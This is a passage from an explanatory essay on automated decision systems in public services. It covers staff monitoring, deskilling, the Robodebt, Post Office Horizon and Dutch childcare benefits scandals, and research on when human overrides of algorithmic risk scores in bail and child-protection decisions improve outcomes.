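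Managers can also see more of what each person does. In the same survey, 71% of nurses said that hospitals could trace activities to individual nurses, and 51% said that managers used AI-derived data in performance reviews or coaching. But 59% said that individual metrics did not show teamwork. A nurse who spends 20 minutes helping a colleague turn a heavy patient may look slow, while the colleague looks efficient. Such help is an unmeasured task of the kind that Holmstrom and Milgrom model.

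The Rotterdam dashboard made coaches compare themselves with one another. Some enjoyed the competition, and others found it threatening. Kersing reports that some coaches concentrated on clients who were likely to make progress, and one admitted registering data only to avoid a manager's questions. Another secretly checked the work of the quality officer who checked hers. Goldsmith and Yang report that environmental police in Brazil whose commanders could follow their movements on a screen gave more weight to measurable things, such as how often they patrolled, than to their own judgment of the situation.

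Tracking can reduce what managers know. A third of the nurses in the Black Book survey said they were less willing to report a near miss, an error that could have harmed a patient but didn't. Hospitals rely on staff to volunteer these reports, and a nurse who already feels watched has less reason to put her own mistakes on record.

Finally, staff talk to their managers about different things. Fifty-five percent of the nurses surveyed said that dashboards had replaced direct discussion of clinical context. In Rotterdam, the monthly meetings continued, but one team manager said he no longer read through clients' files with his coaches and instead asked how the coaches were doing and what they could improve. Some coaches preferred this, and one called it "positive control" because both sides had the same numbers and neither could make unsupported claims. But in the old meetings, a manager could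 hear why a particular client was not ready for work.

The dashboard also gave some frontline staff power over others. Experienced coaches with an interest in data became "key-users", who could ask for new fields if these would help every team. Specialised teams, which worked with groups such as asylum seekers and former prisoners, needed different information but could not get it added. Kersing reports that the manager in charge eventually left two of these teams out of the project.

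### What clients and staff gain

The old Dutch grant office is a good argument for automation. Software with no field for a student's sex or car cannot reduce a grant because of either. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies that found decisions followed the law much more closely when expert systems fully supported them. *Digital discretion*, a literature review by Busch and Henriksen (2018), suggests more broadly that technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones.

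Automated systems give equal treatment to cases that look the same on record. Two drivers photographed at the same speed get the same fine, even if only one passed a visible sign. For most drivers this is fairer than depending on a police officer's mood. The driver who never saw a sign is worse off, and she needs someone with the authority to consider her evidence.

A dashboard can also correct a less obvious kind of favouritism. Some Rotterdam coaches admitted that, under pressure, they mostly helped the clients who contacted them and neglected less vocal ones. Most of the staff interviewed agreed that the dashboard helped correct this, because a coach could list every client she had not seen for three months.

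Some systems do reduce paperwork. In the Swedish municipality of Mölndal, software took over routine eligibility checks, which left caseworkers more time for clients. Goldsmith and Yang add that caseworkers helped design and adjust the rules. Dutch parents usually only have to check a child-benefit application that the agency has already filled in. The difference from Rotterdam may be in who supplies the data. The benefit agency reuses the birth record, whereas Rotterdam's coaches had to copy information by hand from a questionnaire into the main database.

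Nurses can benefit in the same way. The University of California says that its emergency staff once had to put every patient through a laborious sepsis protocol, with repeated checks and fluids, and that an AI model now helps them rule out patients who are not seriously at risk. This is an employer's account of its own system, and reducing this work is only worthwhile if the model rarely misses a case. The Epic Sepsis Model did badly at catching cases in an independent test. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with its model, and that a second version performs better.

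### Loss of skill

People keep a skill by using it and finding out whether they were right. If software makes the decision, or shows its answer before the worker has formed her own, she gets less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that organisations expect people to take over when an automatic system fails, even though the system has removed the everyday practice that would prepare them.

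The effect of automation on frontline work depends on which cases the software takes. Suppose five officers each decide 100 applications a week, ten of them complicated. Software then handles 80% of all the applications, all of them simple, and the office keeps one officer for the remaining 100. Fifty of these are complicated, so she gets five times as much practice with hard cases as before. But a new recruit has fewer easy cases to learn on and no longer has four colleagues to ask.

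An organisation can also lose a skill without any individual forgetting it. When prosecutors and judges dealt with Dutch traffic offences, each case required a legal judgment. Bovens and Zouridis found that staff at the collection agency only entered data, checked addresses and handled payments. If the agency later wanted to consider drivers' circumstances, it would have to hire or train people to do so.

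The most direct evidence that individuals lose skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of cases before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall.

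Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. They could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well but had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position and recognising a failed instrument. If frontline work is similar, a screener might keep her telephone manner long after she has lost the habit of thinking about what a call means.

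The best evidence against a general loss of skill comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 agents at a company that introduced software to suggest replies. With the software, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. During outages, agents who had used the software still worked faster than before its introduction, which suggests they had learned from its suggestions. The most experienced agents gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

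These results are compatible, because novices can learn from software that shows them what good colleagues do, while experts may stop practising what they already do well. The software's design probably matters too, since an agent can study a suggested reply as an example, but a screener learns very little about how to judge a call from a score between 1 and 20.

People can perform worse with software without having lost any skill. Putri and Syahrina describe a Dutch study in which paralegals predicted judges' decisions correctly 67% of the time on their own and 48% of the time with an automated system. The system may have misled them without reducing their ability to work unaided. To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to take the software away and test people again, as the Polish study in effect did.

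Child-protection screeners would be harder to test than doctors, who can learn from a laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma. A screener seldom finds out what happened after she dismissed a call. Without that feedback, years of practice may have made her more confident but no more accurate. If so, she has less skill for automation to erode than she believes.

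## When organisations believed the system over their staff

Unlike a child-protection screener, a benefits officer who has a client's payslips can see at once when an income figure is wrong. In Australia, Britain and the Netherlands, public organisations kept making mistakes for years after people with strong evidence told them about the errors.

These cases come from public inquiries, which governments hold after disasters but not when staff object to a system and turn out to be mistaken. The cases therefore cannot show how often organisations wrongly disregard the people close to the facts. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Britain's Horizon system were also far simpler than Allegheny County's model. Robodebt applied a fixed rule to tax data, Horizon kept accounts, and neither learned from past cases. The Dutch benefits office did use a learning model to choose applications for checks, but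 the warning its managers disregarded was about decisions officials had made.

### An average in place of a payslip

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated search for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Critics named it Robodebt. Recipients told the department what they had earned each fortnight, and the tax office had a record of their annual pay. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program spread the annual pay evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with each fortnightly report. If the average was higher, the department asked the recipient to prove that she had not under-reported, and demanded the money back if she did not.

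Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a year by working 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. In the other 13 she has no job, reports no earnings and receives benefit. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. She correctly received A$6,500 for the 13 fortnights without work. Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, or A$650 in all, so the program calculates that she owes A$5,850.

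A second woman earns A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year but claims benefit in 13 of them and reports no earnings. She does owe A$5,850. The two women have the same annual pay and made the same reports, so no calculation from those records can distinguish their cases, though their payslips would show the difference.

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch had only prompted a compliance officer to review the file, about 20,000 times a year. Under the new scheme, a mismatch became a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. The scheme checked records back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips that were more than five years old.

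This arrangement could also make the program look more accurate than it was, especially if many people gave up on disputing false debts. In a hypothetical case, the department writes to 1,000 people, 500 of whom owe nothing. If 300 of those 500 use payslips to disprove their debts, 700 debts stand, 200 of them false. Counting all 700 as correct would put the program's accuracy at 70%, when it was 50%.

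An Australian Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* that the Robodebt scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

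### What Australian officials knew and reported

Officials raised objections before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. In January 2015, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, an official named Kimber drafted an email warning that the proposal fundamentally changed how the system assessed income, without support in policy or legislation. A later version was milder. The submission to the cabinet's spending committee that March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacles.

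Frontline staff objected once the scheme was running. Early in 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her supervisor and the Compliance Help Desk that averaged income would create debts where none existed. She complained that staff had to "ignore evidence that no debt exists", and described this as being asked to commit fraud. Supervisors and help desks can usually explain a national procedure, but they seldom have the power to change it.

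In January 2017, when the scheme was already under heavy public criticism, the department's secretary emailed all staff, including Taylor, to say that nothing had changed in how the department assessed income. The Canberra Times reports that she was one of several public servants who later told a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, that managers had not taken their concerns seriously. The commission concluded that there had been "constant misrepresentation" on this point, in a passage read out by the minister Bill Shorten (Shorten, in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*).

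Other staff came forward only near the end of the inquiry. Johnson (2023) reported on anonymous submissions in which frontline workers wrote that they and their managers had known the debts were illegal. These submissions are weak evidence of what staff knew while the scheme was running, because they are anonymous and were written after it collapsed. Taylor's messages are much stronger evidence because she wrote them in 2016. Another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, has sued the government, alleging that she was mistreated after raising her own objections (Neilson, 2026, *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment*).

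Outside bodies also had doubts. The tax office wrote to Human Services in December 2016 about the use of its data, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017. The royal commission found that, at a meeting that month, senior Social Services official Serena Wilson did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 legal advice. The Ombudsman later received it with new advice that supported the opposite conclusion. The commission considered the new advice incorrect and found that its author had been under pressure. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and Human Services restarted it.

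The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in 2026. It found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the cabinet submission was being prepared. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It made these findings on the balance of probabilities and had too little admissible evidence to refer either official to prosecutors.

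According to an official assessment quoted by The New Daily (2024), public servants "lost their objectivity" and drowned out criticism while they pursued an operational objective. This is a more ordinary explanation than deliberate deception by two people, which cannot account for everyone who read a complaint and did nothing. The behaviour it describes resembles crowding out, with recovered money as the measured part of the work and the correctness of each debt as the unmeasured part.

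The scheme ended after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told it in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. It later cancelled the existing debts, repaid what it had collected and agreed to a settlement of A$1.8 billion.

The royal commission found that the scheme was flawed from the outset, often produced inaccurate results and caused suffering to recipients and their families. The preface to the commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, including "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff on new programs and a requirement that senior executives spend some time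 in frontline jobs.

### Horizon's missing money

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the company now known as Fujitsu, in its branches. The sub-postmasters who run most branches are contractors, not employees, but they did the frontline work and knew what had happened at their own counters.

At the end of each accounting period, a sub-postmaster counted the branch's cash and stock. Horizon used the recorded transactions to calculate how much there should be, and if the count was lower, the difference was a shortfall. A shortfall could come from theft, a mistake at the counter or a software fault. The High Court's *Horizon Issues* judgment (2019) describes a fault found at Dalmellington in Scotland. When a sub-postmaster recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, the screen froze, and pressing a key repeatedly made Horizon record it four times.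 The branch then appeared to be £24,000 short.

The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, and the Post Office treated shortfalls as losses of that kind. According to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the Post Office also prosecuted people in England and Wales from 2000 to 2013, using Horizon data as proof that money had really gone missing and that only theft, false accounting or fraud could explain it. Prosecuting authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland also relied on the data.

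Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the Post Office's helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. In 2007 a High Court judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He had no lawyer and could not do so. A bill of about £321,000 for the Post Office's legal costs bankrupted him.

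### The presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly at the relevant time unless there is evidence that it was not. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, partly because it thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by wrong data entry. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, just as the Post Office was starting to install Horizon.

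The presumption requires an accused person only to point to some evidence of a fault, not to prove her innocence. The prosecution must then address that evidence. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could reveal a fault in Horizon, while the sub-postmaster saw only a total on her screen and could not tell from it whether it was correct. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in the accounts as a definite loss and leaving the accused to show that there had been none.

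Some presumption of this kind is convenient, since prosecutors would otherwise need an expert witness for every phone bill and breath test. But even when a system is right nearly all the time, many of the large shortfalls it reports can be false. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts monthly, which makes 144,000 sets of accounts a year, and the software creates a large false shortfall in one set in 10,000, or about 14 a year. If thieves take large sums from 20 branches a year, there are about 34 large shortfalls, and about two in five are false. These numbers are invented, but they show why a court needs to know more than how reliable the software is in general.

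In July 2013, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office on prosecutions, warned it that an expert witness from Fujitsu had not told courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office stopped prosecuting that autumn, but lawyers for people already convicted did not see Clarke's advice until 2020.

### What the Horizon inquiry has found so far

Volume 1 deals mainly with the harm to sub-postmasters and compensation, but it also includes several findings about what people knew. Some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could show false losses. Sub-postmasters began to complain almost as soon as the system was in place. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that it could make such errors, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

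Sir Wyn Williams, the judge who chairs the inquiry, has promised to set out the evidence for these findings about what was known in later volumes. In July 2026 he announced that he would publish the remaining five volumes together and was still some months from finishing them (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). He was then sending warning letters to people he intended to criticise, who have a right to reply before publication. In November 2026 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website still offered only Volume 1. Police were concentrating on 15 suspects and did not expect to have files ready for charging decisions before late 2027 (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*).

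According to Rowe, more than 700 branch managers were convicted. Many more people repaid money that had never been missing. The inquiry counted about 10,000 eligible claimants across the compensation schemes and expected at least hundreds more. The Post Office's response to Volume 1, *We apologise unreservedly*, reported payments of over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people.

The branches still use Horizon, despite the group lawsuit that exposed its errors. Williams at first assumed that the current version, from 2017, was much more robust, but he wrote in Volume 1 that evidence from Fujitsu and sub-postmasters had made him less sure.

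### A legal warning in the Netherlands

A computer's output played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration's benefits office paid parents in advance towards the cost of childcare and reclaimed the money if they broke the conditions. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule. For example, if a family received €10,000, had to contribute €1,000 itself and could prove that it had paid only €900, the office would demand the full €10,000 back.

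Officials also treated groups of parents as suspects. In 2014 the office stopped payments to several hundred families because it suspected the childminding agency they all used. It had not yet established whether each family had done anything wrong. In March 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled against the office in one of these families' cases.

Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote a memo that month advising that the office had acted wrongly towards the families and ought to compensate them. Her superiors did not take the advice, and she later told a parliamentary committee that they had stopped involving her in the matter. In August the National Ombudsman also called for compensation in a report on 232 of the families, but the office did not pay it for years. Parliament saw Palmen's memo only in the autumn of 2020.

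The committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), appeared that December and found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also blamed Parliament for the harsh legislation and the administrative courts for upholding the all-or-nothing rule for so long. The government resigned in January 2021. Nearly four years later, Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

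Palmen's evidence was a court ruling and her reading of the law, not the knowledge of a particular person that a nurse or screener has. Her managers could have checked it with any other lawyer, so they cannot have disregarded it for being too vague or too hard to record.

### The three cases compared

| | Robodebt | Horizon | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the contrary evidence | Recipients with payslips, compliance officers, government lawyers | Sub-postmasters, Fujitsu employees, a barrister | Parents, a legal adviser |
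| What channel they had | Supervisors, a help desk, the Ombudsman | A helpline, their own court cases | A memo to managers, appeals, the Ombudsman |
| Who bore the burden of proof | The recipient | The sub-postmaster, in practice | The parent |
| What ended the error | A court challenge and the Solicitor-General's advice in 2019 | A group lawsuit that succeeded in 2019 | Court rulings, journalists and members of Parliament, from 2019 |

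In each case, some evidence came from people who knew what had happened to an individual, and some came from a lawyer who knew the general practice was doubtful. A manager can dismiss a single complaint as an exception, and will often be right. Doing so is less excusable once a lawyer has said that the rule itself may be unlawful, because the manager should then expect such complaints. None of the organisations seems to have put the two kinds of evidence together in time to prevent most of the harm.

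The reporting channels dealt with people one at a time, which made software faults harder to recognise. Castleton's 91 calls concerned one branch, and a helpline worker who took one of them could not easily tell a software fault from carelessness or dishonesty by the sub-postmaster. The pattern became much clearer when people in different branches compared their experiences. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the magazine published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. An alliance formed the same year, and about 555 claimants eventually sued together.

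The burden of proof also left errors unrecorded. A sub-postmaster who covered a false shortfall from her savings left accounts that balanced, and a parent who repaid a benefit without appealing gave the office no reason to doubt its decision. Managers who later checked their files for errors would have found fewer than had occurred. Hospitals and child-protection agencies should expect the same problem wherever a correction depends on the person with the least time, money or documentation.

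Success in court also required resources that few individuals had. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money opposing the sub-postmasters, according to Computer Weekly. Alan Bates, who led them, won about 16 years after he began his campaign, based on the chronology in Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026).

Although outside review was cheaper and quicker, it failed in two ways. Australia's Ombudsman could have halted Robodebt's return in 2017 with a critical report, but officials had misled him about the legal advice. The Dutch Ombudsman reached the right conclusion that year but could only recommend compensation, which the benefits office could refuse.

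## Whether overriding the system improves decisions

Colleen Taylor, Lee Castleton and Sandra Palmen each contradicted an organisation and were right, but another worker who disagrees with a system might do better to follow it. That depends on how strong her evidence is, which nobody has checked in most workplaces. Where researchers have compared overrides with the system's choices, staff have often made results worse on average, although some workers improved them, as did overrides in some kinds of case.

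### How strong the evidence has to be

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows when an override is justified. It is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A risk of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds from the score × likelihood ratio.

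The likelihood ratio is the share of dangerous cases in which the evidence appears, divided by the share of safe cases in which it appears. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally common in both and doesn't help the worker tell them apart. Both shares should be calculated from cases with the same recorded data, because the score already reflects that data.

Suppose a child-protection hotline investigates a family when the risk to the child is at least 20%. This threshold makes sense if the agency considers a missed danger four times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. A frightened neighbour calls, and the system scores the risk at 5%. Her fear justifies an override only if callers are at least 4.75 times as likely to sound this frightened when a child is in danger as when the child is not. This minimum likelihood ratio is the odds at the threshold (20/80) divided by the odds at the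 score (5/95).

Now suppose that 50 of 1,000 calls with a score of 5% concern a child in danger. The screener hears fear in 60% of those 50 calls. The table shows what she should do if she also hears it in 10% or 20% of the 950 safe calls. All the figures are invented.

| | Fear in 10% of safe calls | Fear in 20% of safe calls |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 3 |
| Dangerous calls with fear | 30 | 30 |
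| Safe calls with fear | 95 | 190 |
| Risk when the screener hears fear | 24% | 14% |
| Right decision | Investigate | Dismiss |

The dangerous calls are the same in both columns, so the right decision depends on how often callers sound frightened when nothing is wrong. A screener is unlikely to remember those calls as well as the ones that ended badly.

Even justified overrides usually turn out to be unnecessary. In the first column, the screener should investigate all 125 calls in which she hears fear, and 95 of those investigations will find no danger. A manager who judged each override by its outcome would think she was usually wrong.

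The further the score is from the threshold, the stronger the evidence needed to override it. To override a score of 1%, the screener would need evidence that is about 25 times as common in dangerous cases as in safe ones. At a score of 10%, it would need to be only 2.25 times as common. To dismiss a call with a score of 40%, the screener would need evidence that is at least 2.7 times as common in safe cases as in dangerous ones.

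Screeners in Allegheny County could not do this calculation from the scores they saw. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* explains that the scores, which run from 1 to 20, divide the predicted probabilities into twenty bands of equal size. They rank children, so a score of 5 does not mean a 5% risk.

### Broken legs and evidence counted twice

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override in the 1950s. A formula predicts with 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the formula. If a freshly broken leg is, for example, 100 times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go to the cinema, the odds that he will go fall from 9 to 0.09, and the probability falls from 90% to about 8%.

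A broken leg is a good reason to override a formula's prediction that someone will go to the cinema, because it is easy to verify, its effect is obvious, and it is too rare for anyone to have included it in the formula. Most reasons workers have for doubting a score are weaker. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a statistical prediction find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong changes than right ones.

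Hotline staff do sometimes know a fact that makes the score a poor guide to the decision. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a referral that a judge had ordered after a boy's hearing in a juvenile court. The family had a long history with the county, and the score was 20, the maximum. Although the family's history was still worrying, the caseworker wanted to dismiss the referral because the boy was already in custody, where an investigation of his home would do nothing for him.

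A worker can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a caller mentions that other people have reported the family before. Across all families, earlier reports might be six times as common where a child is in danger. But the model has already used the reports on file, so among families with the same file, hearing about them again has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A screener who multiplies the odds by 6 will raise the estimated risk from 5% to 24%, even though the caller has added no new information.

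Two pieces of new evidence can also overlap. If two neighbours ring separately and each call has a ratio of 3, their combined ratio is 9, which raises the risk from 5% to 32%. If the second neighbour rings only because the first told her to, the combined ratio is still about 3 and the risk rises only to about 14%.

To avoid double counting, staff need to know what the score includes, and they may be mistaken about it. Nine of the 13 hotline staff whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed believed that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services. The county says that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, compared with similar families who received none. One supervisor pointed out that other records more common among poor families, such as those on mental health treatment, could still raise their scores. A screener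 who marks down every poor family's score may therefore be correcting for a fault that exists in only some cases.

### Bail judges and the algorithm

Bail is a good setting for testing overrides because the law may give judges only one aim. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges may consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. The city gives judges a risk assessment that adds up points for age, criminal record, current charges and the like, and recommends release or detention. From October 2016 to March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

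A judge may override the algorithm just because she prefers to release more people, or fewer, than its designers intended. To separate this preference from skill at judging risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those defendants with the expected rate if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

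Some of the people the algorithm would have released stayed in jail, so how they would have behaved if released is unknown. This is the selective labels problem again. The researchers could work around it because the court's rota assigned defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges more or less at random. For each cut-off on the risk scale, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate misconduct if everyone below the cut-off had been released.

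This step matters because, if the researchers had simply assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The 90% figure comes from extending a trend, and other ways of extending it put the share between 87% and 98%. It describes each judge's decisions as a whole, so a judge who did worse may have made many good overrides and a larger number of bad ones. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the average rate.

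Angelova and colleagues also report that 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. This result is much less secure, because their other estimates range from 41% to 92%, and the share falls to 8% if only release without money bail counts as release. Judges set money bail in nearly half of cases, and a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail. Some judges may therefore have been poor at predicting who could pay but better than the main estimate suggests at predicting who was dangerous. Nearly all judges still did worse than the algorithm under this narrower definition.

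Among the 83% of defendants who were released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody, which implies that the jailed defendants were on average less risky than the released ones. Releasing everybody would still have increased the number who missed court or were arrested again, from about 13 to nearly 15 of every 100 defendants.

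The city's algorithm was also a modest benchmark. When the researchers replaced its points system with a machine-learning model that used the same inputs, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges did not simply follow the algorithm more. Angelova and colleagues found that good and bad judges overrode it about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. (For these comparisons, they counted a judge as low-skilled if she was at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm and as high-skilled otherwise, so the high-skilled group includes some doubtful cases.)

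To find the difference between high-skilled and low-skilled judges, they built a model that used only the recorded information to predict whom each group would release. They could then compare a judge's real decisions with those she would have made by following her group's usual pattern. Following either group's pattern would have led to almost the same misconduct rate, slightly higher than the algorithm's. But high-skilled judges did better than their group's pattern, and low-skilled judges did worse.

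The misconduct rate under high-skilled judges was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, so they seem to have learned something useful in the courtroom, such as a defence lawyer's account of a defendant's ties to the local community. Low-skilled judges did 3.5 points worse than the algorithm, and 3.1 of those points came from departures that the recorded facts could not predict. These judges presumably heard similar information in court but gave weight to the wrong parts of it.

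A wrong reason to override the system might be a recent, unrelated case. One test looked at judges who had just heard the case of a defendant arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such an arrest gives almost no information about the next, unrelated defendant, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. Yet release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts before recovering. The fall came from low-skilled judges, while high-skilled judges showed no significant change. Release rates fell by 10.0 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. Misconduct among the people released hardly changed, although that estimate is imprecise.

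A court would struggle to identify the better judges from their backgrounds. Years of experience, a law degree, sex, race and political party had no clear connection with performance, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skilled group. Past performance was a better guide, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

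### Wrong scores on the Allegheny hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County produced an accidental test of whether staff notice a bad score. After the screening tool went live in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a family with several entries on file as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. Staff did not know about the fault. The county later recalculated the scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the scores staff saw with those they should have seen.

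Staff followed wrong scores less often than right ones. They investigated 66% of all referrals that the screen marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those marked by mistake, even though a supervisor had to approve every dismissal of a marked case. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among referrals that showed a score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest.

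Investigators' later decisions suggest that staff were right to override the system. Among investigated families in the same band of scores, the county later offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This comparison is imperfect because investigators could see much of the same history as the screeners.

Screeners had strong evidence for overriding the model because they could open the county's database and see the earlier reports that the model had counted as zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they were used to reading these files. The episode is good evidence that staff who can see the original records will catch some errors in a score. It is much weaker evidence that they can judge what the records never contained, such as the fear in a caller's voice.

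Long experience did not make staff better at catching the faulty scores. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Lingwei Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) divided the hotline's 76 screeners into 11 seniors who had worked there before the tool, 16 juniors who had started after it, and 49 temporary staff. Among referrals with no mandatory label, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by 14 to 15 percentage points in all three groups, compared with similar referrals that showed a correct score. Scores that were too high had little effect, so families with inflated scores benefited less from human review.

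Senior staff followed the score less closely than junior staff. With other facts about the referral held equal, a score ten points higher raised the chance of an investigation by about 8 percentage points for seniors and 11 for juniors. Seniors also investigated more families at every score. Cheng and Chouldechova do not claim that either group decided better, because they had no good measure of whether a child had been harmed. They also could not observe the caller's tone or background noise, so they could not rule out that supervisors gave seniors the more alarming calls.

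### Racial disparities

Staff can also change who bears the system's errors. Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions Allegheny County's staff made using the tool from August 2016 to May 2018 with those that would have resulted from investigating every child with a score of 15 or more.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 |
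| Tool alone (simulated) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

The tool's gap varies with the cut-off and is among the largest at 15. But at every cut-off from 10 to 20, the tool alone would have produced a wider gap than the staff did.

Staff narrowed the gap without disagreeing with the tool in only one direction. They dismissed 22.3% of all the Black children and 17.6% of all the white children against the tool's advice. They also investigated 13.1% of the Black children and about 19.5% of the white children whom the tool would have dismissed. (The paper prints 29.5% for the last figure, but only 19.5% fits its own totals.)

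It is less clear why they did this. Five caseworkers said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. Others said they ignored race and looked at the whole referral. If so, the gap narrowed as a side effect of giving less weight to long histories with public services. The interviews took place in July 2021, three years after the last of the decisions, so the answers may reflect how staff had come to think about the tool since then.

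Staff can narrow the gap between groups without making decisions more accurate, because the level of danger may differ between groups. Staff also do not always reduce disparities. Cheng and Chouldechova report that judges in Kentucky overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants of moderate risk than for similar white defendants. On the Allegheny hotline, the same study found no direct link between a child's race and the screener's decision after accounting for the software fault and the details of the referral.

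### Overriding a price

Retailers can block managers' decisions at random and measure the effect on sales, an experiment that courts and child-protection agencies cannot run. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) describe such an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*. The company let its merchants override a data-driven tool for making decisions about its products, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

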